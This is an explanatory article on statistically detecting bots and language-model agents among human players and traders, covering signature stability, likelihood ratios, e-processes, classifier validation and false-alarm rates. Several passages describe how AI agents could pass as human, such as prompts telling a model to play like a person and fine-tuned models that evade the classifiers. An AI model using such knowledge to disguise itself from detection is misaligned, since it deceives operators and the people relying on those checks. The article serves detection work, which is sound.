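A program's behaviour can change far more abruptly than a person's, because its owner can alter it. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models' risk attitudes depend on details that should not matter. Each model chose between a guaranteed 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, answering each question 50 times. The researchers then varied the wording, the order of the options and the form of the answer.

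GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 were almost perfectly stable. The value they placed on the gamble moved by less than 0.2 tokens, excluding the most disruptive fifth of the rewordings. For Claude Opus 5, it moved by almost one token when the options swapped places, and by about 1.5 when the model saw all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as more stable than the others, but its figures measure how far the answers moved, so they show the opposite.

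Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable because they calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the larger one. The calculation gives the same answer regardless of how the question is worded. This fits their finding that older models came closer to risk neutrality when the format made the calculation easier.

The signatures were not stable in every setting. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the average payoff when it was worth $10 million. Kimi K3 valued the token gamble at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a person. An operator could therefore unintentionally change the model's apparent risk attitude by mentioning in the prompt that the winnings belong to a person.

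Sampling settings also affect how consistently a model repeats its choices. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at zero the model should always choose its most probable answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that the settings that make a model most repeatable may be the least like its ordinary use. Even at zero, small numerical differences between runs or an unannounced update by the provider can change the answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends retesting at zero temperature too.

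A signature can disappear in newer versions of a model. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral on their scale. An observer who recognised OpenAI's models by their caution would have missed the newer ones.

### What happens to the error rates

When a signature shifts, a threshold that worked before may have very different error rates, and the observer may not notice. Suppose that on one poker site, people change some habit after an average of 60% of their losses, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the known programs do so after an average of 25%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. An observer who flags every account below 35% will catch 84% of the programs and wrongly flag 5% of the people.

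The observer then uses the same threshold on another site, where people average 50% and the operators run a newer model that averages 45%. The detection rate falls to 16% and the false-alarm rate rises to 16%. The table applies each site's rates to 900 people and 100 programs.

| | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Programs flagged | 84 | 16 |
| People flagged | 43 | 143 |
| Total flagged | 127 | 159 |
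| Share of flagged accounts that are programs | 66% | 10% |

The number of flagged accounts rises by only a quarter, so nothing looks badly wrong, but nine in ten flagged accounts now belong to people. The observer could discover this only by testing accounts whose owners are known.

### A checking routine

The check can begin with accounts already known to be human or automated. The observer splits each account's record into odd and even sessions, measures the signature in both halves, and calculates the intraclass correlation (ICC). If the ICC is low, the signature is too noisy to use at that number of choices. The observer then compares the earlier half of the record with the later half. If the odd and even sessions match but the early and late ones do not, the players have probably changed over time, and a larger sample from the same period will not help.

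The next step is to apply the threshold, unchanged, to a task that was not used to choose it. For poker, this could be a different stake level or number of players, or tournaments instead of cash games. The observer should report the detection and false-alarm rates separately for each task, because an average could hide a game in which the test fails. This check matters most for imitators, because they may resemble people on some tasks and not on others.

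The observer also has to hold out whole programs, because new sessions from a familiar program usually resemble the old ones and are an easy test. With six models, as in Rong and colleagues' study, the observer could set the threshold using five, test it on the sixth, and repeat this until each model has been held out. Leaving out all of a provider's models at once is better, in case they behave alike. Each held-out model should play under several prompts and temperatures, including a prompt that tells it to play like a person. The lowest detection rate is the best guide to how well an unfamiliar program might escape detection. The observer should also hold out beginners, experts and customers of other sites as separate groups.

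The observer should repeat the tests on a schedule and after every major model release, recording the date, exact version, prompt and sampling settings. Rerunning an old version under the same settings can reveal an unannounced update. Testing the same human volunteers each time shows whether practice or a change in popular strategies has shifted the range of human choices, and testing new volunteers shows whether the original group has become unusual.

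The observer should decide beforehand what result would suspend the test. For example, if the false-alarm rate is really 5%, ten or more false alarms among 100 people would occur only about 3% of the time. Ten or more would therefore be a good reason to stop flagging accounts until the observer has set a new threshold and tested it on other people.

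## Deciding how many choices are needed

Even a stable signature is of little use when the record is too short. The number of choices needed depends mainly on how much people and programs differ on that signature, and can range from a few dozen to tens of thousands.

### How evidence adds up

For a single choice, the likelihood ratio is the probability that a program would make it divided by the probability that a person would. Suppose a program enters 45% of its poker hands and a person enters 20%. When the player enters a hand, the ratio is 45/20, or 2.25, which favours the program. When the player folds, it is 55/80, or 0.69, which favours the person.

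If the choices are independent, the observer multiplies the ratios. A player who enters, folds and enters again has a ratio of about 3.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each hand entered adds 0.811 and each fold subtracts 0.375. If the program is playing, the average gain per hand is 0.45 × 0.811 − 0.55 × 0.375, or 0.159. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With two options, where the program chooses the first with probability p and the person with probability q, it is:

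D = p × log(p/q) + (1−p) × log((1−p)/(1−q))

D is zero when the two rates are equal and positive otherwise. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that the logarithm of the evidence, divided by the number of observations, approaches D in the long run. Swapping p and q changes D slightly. If the person is playing, the logarithm of the evidence moves towards "person" by an average of 0.138 per hand.

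The formula fails if the observer's model gives some choice a probability of zero, because one misclick could then count as infinite evidence. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) avoid this in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* by mixing 1% of purely random choice into every distribution.

### Two examples from poker

An observer who wants a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 needs roughly 4.605/D hands, because the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605.

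| | Entering hands: 45% or 20% | Folding: 74% or 73% |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain per hand | 0.159 | 0.000256 |
| Hands needed on average | 29 | 18,000 |
| Hands needed for a 95% chance of reaching 100 to 1 | 85 | 51,000 |

The first pair of rates is roughly what Rong and colleagues found for GPT-5.4 and the more cautious language models, though a person could easily play at either rate. The second pair gives the folding rates of Pluribus and the professionals. The last row is larger because luck affects every record. After 29 hands, the program will have reached 100 to 1 a little less than half the time.

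The suspect accounts at QQPK had about 1,500 hands each. If the only clue were a folding rate of 74% rather than 73%, that many hands would typically give a ratio of just 1.5 to 1. All 10,000 hands of the Pluribus match would give about 13 to 1. For small differences, the number of hands needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples that number.

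The odds that a player is a program depend on both the likelihood ratio and the share of accounts that are programs. If only 1% of accounts are programs, a ratio of 100 brings the odds to about even. Odds of 100 to 1 would require a ratio of 9,900, which takes about 58 hands in the first example. That is only twice as many hands as a ratio of 100 takes, because the ratios from individual hands multiply together.

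The observer can often save far more hands by considering the situation in which each choice was made. Suppose a program folds 84% of the time in early seats and 64% in late seats, while a person folds 79% and 67%. If each plays equally often in early and late seats, their overall rates are again 74% and 73%. But an observer who compares early and late seats separately needs only about 920 hands instead of 18,000.

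### When choices depend on one another

A player's choices in successive poker hands are not independent. Haaf and colleagues found that folding rates differed after wins and losses, and tiredness or aggressive opponents may also affect a player's choices all evening. Treating these choices as independent overstates the evidence.

A common correction divides the number of choices by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of choices per session and r is the correlation between any two choices in the same session. With r = 0.02, the first example would take 68 hands from a single session instead of 29. The second would take about 54,000 hands in sessions of 100. A single session, however long, is equivalent to at most 1/r independent hands, here 50, so it is better to collect a few hands from each of many sessions than to collect them all in one.

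The observer can estimate this correlation by comparing how much a rate varies between sessions with how much it would vary if the choices were independent. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), six language models played 500 hands at each of ten tables. DeepSeek-v3.2 entered 9.0% of hands, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points between tables. Independent hands would give a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so 500 of its hands provided only as much information about its rate as about 200 independent ones. GPT-5-mini's standard deviation was 1.1 points, less than the 1.9 expected from independent hands. Ten tables are too few to measure either model's spread precisely.

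If the observer knows how the choices depend on one another, no discount is needed, because the likelihood ratio can use separate probabilities for hands played after a win, after a loss and so on.

### When the program's habits are unknown

An observer rarely knows which program to look for. The language models in *Poker Arena* (2026) entered between 14.8% and 32.0% of hands, and those in *Interactive Benchmarks* between 9.0% and 23.7%.

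Testing for the wrong program can be worse than having no test. Suppose the observer looks for a program that enters 45% of hands, but the real one enters 30%. The evidence for a program then falls by an average of 0.019 per hand, so a longer record makes the program look more like a person. The evidence rises on average only if the program enters more than 31.6% of hands. Of the models in *Poker Arena*, only GPT did, at 32.0%, and the evidence would take almost 1,000 hands to reach 100 to 1 in favor of a program.

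The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes two solutions. In a mixture, the observer averages the likelihood ratios for several possible programs. With ten equally weighted candidates, the average is at least a tenth of the best candidate's ratio, so in the first example the observer needs at most about 15 extra hands if the true rate is among the ten. The plug-in method estimates the program's rate from the hands so far and uses that estimate to score the next hand. The estimate must exclude the hand being scored, or even an ordinary record will look suspicious.

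### When people differ from one another

So far we have assumed that every person enters exactly 20% of hands, but a person might enter 35%. After about 115 of that person's hands, the test for 45% against 20% would typically favor the algorithm by 100 to 1, and a longer record would strengthen this wrong conclusion.

Recording more choices gives a more accurate measure of each individual, but it doesn't make people and programs differ more. Suppose people enter 25% of hands on average and programs 35%, and individual rates in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. The table shows how well the entry rate alone can separate the two groups.

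| Hands per account | AUC | Programs caught when 5% of people are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.74 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 41% |
| Unlimited | 0.84 | 41% |

Recording more than about 1,000 hands adds almost no evidence. The correct likelihood ratio compares a randomly chosen program with a randomly chosen person, averaging over the possible rates of entering hands in each group. A typical program enters 35% of hands, and even an unlimited record of its play gives a ratio of only 2.8 to 1. An account would have to enter about 53% of hands to reach 100 to 1.

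At this point, the observer needs different signatures rather than more hands. Four signatures as good as this one would raise the AUC to 0.98 if they were independent, but in practice signatures often overlap.

### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

A site operator will want to check accounts during play, not just at the end. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if it is run once, after a fixed number of choices. Checking twice, halfway through and at the end, raises the rate to about 8%, and ten evenly spaced checks raise it to about 19%. An operator who kept checking indefinitely would eventually flag every honest player, because any record will look unusual at some point by chance.

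*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) demonstrates this in 1,000 simulated surveys in which the feature under test had no effect. Researchers in the simulation checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The conventional test produced far more than 5% false positives, while a test designed for continuous checking stayed below 5%.

Judging each item separately has the same problem. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, consider a detector that flags a writer as soon as any one text looks machine-written. If it clears 99% of human texts, it will still flag 63% of human writers within 100 texts.

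### The e-process

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the observer can check as often as they like. It starts at 1, and if a person is making the choices, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the observer stops.

The running likelihood ratio from the first example qualifies. If the player is a person who enters 20% of hands, the next hand multiplies the ratio by 2.25 with probability 0.2 and by 0.6875 with probability 0.8, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler making fair bets that the player is a program. It may grow by luck, but its expected value stays the same.

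Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can produce strong evidence. Suppose the observer stops as soon as the evidence reaches 100. Under this rule, the expected value of the evidence is still at most 1, so it can reach 100 at most 1% of the time. A threshold of 100 therefore limits false alarms to 1%, however many times the observer checks. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that, for the same reason, a gambler making fair bets has at most an even chance of ever doubling their money.

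The table follows two imaginary players.

| Hands so far | Entered by program | Evidence | Entered by person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5.4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 7 | 14.6 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 9 | 24.0 | 4 | 0.064 |
| 25 | 11 | 39.4 | 5 | 0.032 |
| 30 | 13 | 64.9 | 6 | 0.016 |
| 31 | 14 | 146 | 6 | 0.011 |

The program enters hand 31, which takes its evidence past 100, and the observer flags it. The person's evidence rises at first but then shrinks towards zero.

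A conventional test with a 1% false-alarm rate would need about 55 hands to catch 95% of these programs. The e-process takes about 30 hands on average, but more than about 70 for the slowest 5% of programs to be caught. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a threshold below 100 can still limit false alarms to 1% if the observer sets a maximum number of hands in advance. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) applies an e-process to chess games.

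The 1% limit depends on the observer's model of people. If an honest player enters 25% of hands instead of 20%, the limit rises to about 8%, and at 35% the e-process is certain to flag them eventually. A cautious observer could use 35% as the human rate. The 1% limit would then apply to everyone who enters at most 35% of hands, but catching a program that enters 45% would take about 220 hands.

Chen and Wang's own test does not require the program's rate. It scores each text from the unknown writer, subtracts that score from the score of a randomly chosen human text, and bets on the difference. The size and direction of each bet depend on earlier results. An observer could do the same with poker hands. But the test assumes that a human writer's average score matches the average of the human examples. An unusual person's average might not match, and the test would then eventually flag them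 too.

### A Turing test with one choice at a time

A program can look perfectly human if the observer sees only one choice. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, compared two versions of ChatGPT with 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who had played the same games in online economics classes. The chatbots, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, played every role in six games 30 times:

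- In the dictator game, a player decides how much money to give a partner.
- In the ultimatum game, the partner can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.
- In this version of the trust game, the money an investor sends triples before it reaches the other player, the banker.
- In the bomb game, a player opens up to 100 boxes and earns money for each, but loses everything if one contains a bomb.
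- In the public goods game, four players decide how much to put into a shared fund.
- The last game is a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

For each role, the researchers drew one chatbot choice and one human choice at random, and the choice more common among people won. They repeated this 10,000 times and also matched human choices against each other for comparison.

| Player | Wins | Ties | Losses |
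|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |
| A random person | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |

By this standard, GPT-4 passed and GPT-3.5 failed. GPT-4 did worse than people in only two roles. As an investor, it usually sent half its money, while people tended towards extremes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperated in 91.7% of first rounds, compared with 45.1% for people.

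But a program does best on this test by always making the most common human choice, not by choosing as people do. Suppose 40% of people choose A, 35% choose B and 25% choose C. A program that always chooses A will win 60% of the time, tie 40% and never lose. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an observer who knew the program's habits would identify it every time. Liang (2025) similarly objects in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that real mimicry may also require reproducing the differences between people.

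GPT-4 repeated some choices exactly, offering half the money every time in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. Comparing single choices also ignores their order. After a bomb went off in one round, GPT-3.5 tended to open fewer boxes in the next, as people did to a lesser extent. GPT-4 still tended to open its usual number, though its choices varied more.

*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran the test on five families of chatbots: GPT, Llama, Gemini, Claude and Mistral. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest win rate, 46.4%. All the leading models kept to a narrow range of choices, and none came close to the human distribution. An older GPT-3.5 came closest of all the versions tested, probably because its choices were more varied. Choices also differed between families. GPT-4o opened 14 boxes on average in the bomb game, while Llama and Mistral usually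 opened 50, the number with the highest average payoff. Llama, Claude and Mistral cooperated every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Newer models have the same weakness. Saxena and colleagues reran all the games except the Prisoner's Dilemma with eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Several won more often than people did against other people, and all eight won far more often than a program that picks answers at random. Yet the random program's distribution of answers was closer to the human distribution than any model's was, partly because people's answers also vary widely in some games.

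Repeated choices can expose this lack of variety, but the number needed depends on how much each person's own choices vary. If everyone independently chose A 40% of the time, six A's in a row would give a likelihood ratio of 244 in favour of the program that always chooses A. If people instead repeated their previous choice 80% of the time, in line with the repeat rates for risky gambles, the ratio would pass 100 only after 18 A's in a row. If 40% of people always chose A and the rest never did, the ratio would stay at 2.5 however many choices were observed.

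Most of the people in Mei and colleagues' data played each role only once, so the data cannot show which of these is closest to the truth. Before treating a single account's lack of variety as evidence that an algorithm runs it, an observer needs records of individual people facing the same choice many times.

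## Building a classifier and judging its accuracy

An observer usually combines several usable signatures into one verdict with a classifier trained on records whose makers are known. The observer collects these records, chooses which people and programs to compare, and computes the features (the numbers that summarise each record). The observer then trains the classifier, tests it on decision-makers absent from the training data, and sets a threshold for flagging accounts. A mistake at any step can produce a high accuracy figure that doesn't hold for real accounts.

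### Getting labelled records

The most trustworthy labels come from experiments in which researchers choose the players, as in the Pluribus match and most of the language-model studies. But the human players are often volunteers playing for small sums, and the researchers usually have no reason to disguise the programs. A classifier trained on data from these experiments may do worse on regular players, and on bots whose owners lose money if the site catches them.

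Operators of online games can use their own bans as labels, but these labels miss any bots the operator hasn't caught. Suppose a site has 900 people and 100 bots and has banned the 50 most obvious bots. A researcher labels those 50 as programs and the other 950 accounts as people. A new classifier then flags 45 of the banned bots, 20 of the other 50 bots and 45 of the people. Measured against the researcher's labels, its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 6.8%. The true rates are 65% and 5%.

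The poker site QQPK may be an extreme case. If the anonymous analyst's list of suspected bots is even roughly right, anyone who treated the site's unbanned accounts as human would have mislabelled thousands of bots.

Chung, Park and colleagues (2013), in *A Behavior Analysis-Based Game Bot Detection Approach Considering Various Play Styles*, didn't need bans to tell which players were bots, because the Korean role-playing game Yul-Hyul-Gang-Ho Online sells its players a bot that plays for them. For a month, they logged the attacks, movements and collected items of 20,543 human players and 10,282 bots every five minutes. Their best classifier was right 96% of the time on equal numbers of humans and bots. But these bots were legal, so their owners had no reason to disguise them, and illegal bots may be harder to catch.

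Trading records seldom show what kind of trader placed an order. *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents* (Wilinski, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a simulated market in which the traders are 1,590 programs of 15 types. A classifier trained with labels identified the type correctly 99% of the time. Without labels, the researchers could only group traders that behaved alike and then check which types each group contained. Nine groups gave an accuracy of 94%, but 15 groups, the true number of types, gave only 75%. Someone with real, unlabelled data could not tell that the second grouping was worse.

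Some real trading records have labels. A rule in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, requires investment firms to identify the person or algorithm behind certain decisions. The rule covers trades that a firm makes for itself or for clients who have given it discretion, so it wouldn't reveal a private customer's bot.

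A lack of good labels can also make it hard to justify a detection project to the people paying for it. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* describes a cancelled poker project in which the technical team thought the work was going well, but the owners grew impatient because nobody could tell them when it would be finished or how well it would work. Setting aside some labelled accounts at the start would at least let such a team measure its progress.

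### Choosing comparison groups and features

Ideally, the people and programs in the training data make their choices under the same conditions. Randomly assigning decisions to them comes closest to this. Gyurkó, Lyons and colleagues (2014), in *Extracting information from the signature of a financial data stream*, studied orders that a trading team had randomly given to one of two algorithms to carry out. The two sets of orders were similar in size and timing, so any consistent difference in how the market moved during them probably came from the algorithms.

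An observer can rarely assign accounts to people and bots at random, but can compare people with programs that act similarly. *Human vs. machine* (Liaudinskas, 2022) makes this comparison for day traders on the Copenhagen stock exchange. The people showed a substantial disposition effect, a tendency to sell winning investments sooner than losing ones. Algorithms that traded similarly showed no significant effect on average. But *Rationality and Disposition Effect in Algorithmic Trading*, also by Liaudinskas, reports that 17% of the algorithms did sell their winners sooner, because their strategies relied on prices reversing. An observer who treated the effect as proof of a human trader would misclassify these algorithms.

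Differences in playing style can also mislead a classifier. In Chung and colleagues' sample, 27% of the bots had a strongly combat-centred style, compared with 9% of the people, so a classifier trained on everyone could learn to flag combat-centred players as bots. The researchers therefore sorted players into groups with similar behaviour and trained a separate classifier for each group. With 12 basic features, this raised accuracy from 85% to 92%.

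The choice of features can matter more than the choice of method. Wilinski and colleagues reached 85% accuracy with nine features, mostly from earlier research, such as order size and how often a trader cancels orders. Always guessing the most common type of trader would have been right 67% of the time. With these features, one of their two classifiers missed every "fundamentalist", a trader who acts on an estimate of what the asset is really worth. After they added nine more features, including whether a trader tends to buy after prices rise, the same classifier identified between 31% and 82% of each kind of fundamentalist. But the researchers designed the added features partly from their knowledge of the simulated traders' rules, and an observer of real accounts would not know the traders' rules.

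For a poker account, the features could include how often the player enters hands from each seat, how much the player's folding rate differs after losses and after wins, and how often the player repeats a choice in similar hands. The observer should compute them from the same number of hands for every account. Rates from short records vary more, so if the bots have longer records than the people, a classifier may learn to detect long records rather than bots.

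### Training and testing

A random forest is a common classifier that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts records through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player repeated a choice after more than 80% of wins. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the labelled records, and the forest averages the trees' outputs into a score.

With many features and few records, a classifier can memorise its training data. Gyurkó and colleagues had about 340 buy orders to train on and 1,554 candidate features, which described how prices and trading volumes moved during each order. Across 50 random splits of the data, the median AUC was 0.91 on the training orders but only 0.69 on the others.

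To see how well the method could do by chance, the researchers shuffled the labels 50 times and reran it after each shuffle. With shuffled labels, 95% of the AUCs on unseen orders were below 0.59. So the difference between the algorithms was probably real, but much smaller than the training result suggested.

The observer needs separate records for training the classifier, choosing its settings and measuring its final accuracy. Anyone who tries 20 versions and reports the best result on the final test has used that test to choose the settings, so the reported accuracy will be too high.

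As in the stability checks, the test should use people and programs that were not in the training data. Otherwise, the classifier can score well just by recognising individual players. Fifty runs of one language model are more like 50 sessions by one player than 50 different players.

### When the program is unknown

A two-group classifier learns how people differ from the programs in its training data, so it can miss a program that differs from people in some other way. The alternative is to model only people and flag any record too far from the human norm.

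Suppose an observer measures two unrelated features and expresses each as z, the number of standard deviations from the human average. The squared distance from the norm is:

d² = z₁² + z₂²

If each feature follows a bell curve, 5% of people will have a d² above 5.99, so the observer flags any record above that value. The table compares this test with a two-group classifier trained on a program that averages 2 on the first feature and 0 on the second. The comparison assumes that all the programs vary as much as people do.

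| Who made the record | Flagged by two-group classifier | Flagged by human-norm test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5% | 5% |
| The program used in training | 64% | 42% |
| A new program averaging −2 on the first feature | under 1% | 42% |
| A new program averaging 3 on the second feature | 5% | 77% |

The human-norm test is worse at catching the familiar program but much better at catching the new ones. But it also flags unusual people just as readily. If the site's best players also average 3 on the second feature, the test will flag 77% of them. The human sample therefore has to cover as wide a range of players as possible. Even then, a large distance from the norm justifies investigating an account more than it justifies a ban.

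### A detection experiment with 30 tasks

In May 2026, Rmus and colleagues published a test of two-group classifiers on 30 tasks covering decisions, memory, perception and planning. Each task had at most ten trials and took less than a minute. The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 97 after technical problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each went through all the tasks 50 times.

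Everyone used the same web pages, but agents did so through separate software. At each step, an agent received a screenshot and replied with an action, such as the coordinates of a point to click, and the software carried it out.

For each task, the researchers calculated one performance score and a set of "process" features describing how the player went about it. In the Iowa Gambling Task, the process features included the win-stay and lose-shift rates and how much the player explored the decks early on. The researchers then trained a random forest of 200 trees for each task. They trained it on four-fifths of the runs, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth held out each time until they had tested every run.

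| Tasks | AUC from scores alone | AUC from process features |
|---|---|---|
| 13 with no significant difference in scores | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 with a significant difference | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The AUC from process features was almost the same in both groups of tasks, which suggests these features did not only reflect differences in skill. The paper gives an average AUC of 0.77 from scores across all 30 tasks, but the two averages in the table imply 0.69.

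The most relevant result for repeated choices comes from a separate classifier for three decision-making tasks. These were the Iowa Gambling Task; the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which players work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning; and information sampling, in which they uncover numbered tiles before judging which of two rows has the higher values. The researchers combined the features from all three tasks and trained the classifier on people, the three agents and five open models. Its AUC was 0.89 ± 0.03. Some of the models worked only with text, so this classifier probably relied on choices rather than clicks or timing.

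The next table shows how far each agent was from people on these tasks. Each figure is the average gap across a task's features, in standard deviations.

| Agent | Iowa Gambling Task | Card sorting | Information sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.26 |

Each agent was fairly close to people on one task and far from them on at least one other, so an observer who used only one task could easily miss one of the agents. A single feature with a gap of 0.27 would give an AUC of only about 0.58.

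On new runs, the three-task classifier labelled as human 7.6% of GPT-5's runs, none of Gemini's or Claude's, and between 3% and 18% of each open model's. Averaged across the models, it caught about 92% of runs. The researchers don't report how many people it mislabelled as models at the same threshold. If the scores of people and models followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.89 and a detection rate of 92% would mean that it mislabelled more than a third of the people. The real figure could be quite different, but without it nobody can tell whether the classifier would be safe to use.

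### How far the result can be trusted

The comparison between scores and process features is not quite fair. Each task had one score, but most had several process features, and some of these were scores for part of the task. For example, the features for a test of judging which way a figure was walking included accuracy for each direction. Other features measured clicks, cursor movements or timing, so the 0.88 may overstate how well an observer could do from choices alone.

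People and agents also received different instructions. In the information-sampling task, the researchers told people that each tile deducted points and that they should keep these deductions low. The agents' prompt did not mention deductions, though the screenshot may have shown them. In another task, players chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The researchers told people that there were no right or wrong answers, but told agents to "reason about the tradeoff". Some of the differences between people and agents may therefore come from the instructions.

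The training and test data for the 30 tasks included the same three agents, so the average of 0.88 does not show how well the method would detect a new model. The same paper's fine-tuned models, trained to choose as people do, were much harder to detect. All the people came from one website, and 97 is too few to represent experts or people with unusual habits. Each person's measurements were noisy because each task had only ten trials, so longer tasks might separate people from agents better.

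Three of the paper's four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that checks whether users are people, so they have a commercial interest in a positive result. A replication by another group, with new participants and new models, would therefore be especially valuable.

### Can people tell?

Human judges have done much worse, though with less information. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, recruited 647 raters to compare the decisions of people and an early-2023 version of ChatGPT in five economic games. About a third of the raters first saw pairs of decisions without any explanation and had to pick the one ChatGPT had made, and they could earn a bonus for being right. Their success rate is comparable to an AUC.

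In three of the five games, the raters did no better than guessing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they were right 56% of the time. In a game where two players try to name the same planet, they were wrong more often than right, by a margin too large to be chance.

ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but 57% of the people who knew their partner was human also cooperated. If the same share of people cooperated in the pairs that the raters saw, even a judge who knew that ChatGPT always cooperated would have been right only about 72% of the time, because they would have had to guess whenever both players cooperated.

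Raters did better when Dvorak and colleagues also showed them written reasons for the decisions. ChatGPT's reasons tended to be more technical and often mentioned expected payoffs, so the raters then beat chance in every game except the planet game. But this is evidence from writing, not choices. The raters had no labelled examples to learn from and saw only one decision per player in each role, while the classifiers had labelled examples and up to ten trials per task. The gap between 56% and an AUC of 0.88 therefore doesn't show that software is a better judge than a person with the same evidence.

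### Setting the threshold

A classifier with a good AUC can still have a poor detection rate when the observer limits false alarms. If the scores of humans and programs follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUC of 0.88 detects only about half of the programs at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Suppose an observer has a much better classifier, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and uses it on 10,000 accounts. If 2% of them are programs, there are 200 programs and 9,800 people. The classifier flags 180 of the programs and 490 of the people, so only 180 of the 670 flagged accounts, or about 27%, are programs. In general:

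share of flagged accounts that are programs = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Tests on equal numbers of people and bots don't show how often a flagged account would belong to a person when bots are rare. The 96% accuracy that Chung and colleagues report corresponds to a detection rate of about 96% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. If 2% of players were bots, only about a third of the accounts their classifier flagged would be bots.

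Estimating the false-alarm rate also requires a large human sample. If a classifier wrongly flags 5 of 97 people, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 12%. In the example with 10,000 accounts, the share of flagged accounts that are programs could then range from 13% to 48%.

The right threshold depends on what the observer will do with the flagged accounts. A further check does little harm to a human player, but a ban does a lot. An operator who thinks that banning one innocent person is as bad as missing nine bots should ban an account only if it is at least 90% likely to be a bot. If 2% of accounts are bots, reaching 90% requires a likelihood ratio of 441. A flag from the classifier that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans has a likelihood ratio of only 18 (90 divided by 5).

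### Adding a second test

An observer who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold or require a second test to give the same result. The table compares these options for the same 10,000 accounts. Both tests have a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Rule for flagging an account | Programs flagged | People flagged | Share that are programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 180 | 490 | 27% |
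| One test with a higher threshold | 110 | 25 | 82% |
| Two independent tests must agree | 162 | 25 | 87% |
| Two overlapping tests must agree | 162 | 147 | 52% |

Two independent tests produce as few false alarms as the higher threshold but catch many more programs. Together they give a likelihood ratio of 18 × 18, or 324, still short of the 441 that the cautious operator needs for a ban. (The figures for the higher threshold again assume bell-curve scores.)

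In the last row, a person who fails the first test has a 30% chance of failing the second, instead of 5%. This could easily happen, because someone who plays from a memorised chart may look machine-like on both consistency and response to losses. The observer can check by running both tests on players known to be human and counting how many of those who fail one also fail the other. Rmus and colleagues found generally low correlations between features from different tasks, which is encouraging for an observer who can choose the tasks. But an observer with only a poker record has to run every test on the same hands.

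An account also shouldn't be flagged for failing just one of the two tests. Flagging every account that fails either test would catch 99% of the programs but flag almost 10% of the people, and only 17% of the flagged accounts would be programs.

### Signs of a flawed classifier

A classifier can separate the people and programs in a dataset for reasons that have nothing to do with who made the choices. Several results should make an observer suspicious:

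- The AUC drops sharply when the comparison includes only people and programs that perform equally well. The classifier is probably detecting skill.
- People look like programs when they play through the program's interface, for example by reading the game as text and typing their moves. The classifier is probably detecting the interface.
- The same people get different scores when they play for money and when they play for nothing. If the people in the training data were paid and the programs had nothing at stake, the classifier may have learned to detect payment.
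- Changing the instructions moves a program's score a long way. The classifier may have learned how one prompt makes a model behave.
- The AUC on unseen records stays well above 0.5 after the observer shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure. Information about the test records has probably leaked into the training.
- Removing one feature, such as the number of hours played, destroys most of the accuracy. That feature may reflect how the observer collected the records.
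- Average accuracy is high, but the classifier misses one program completely or wrongly flags a large share of one group of people.

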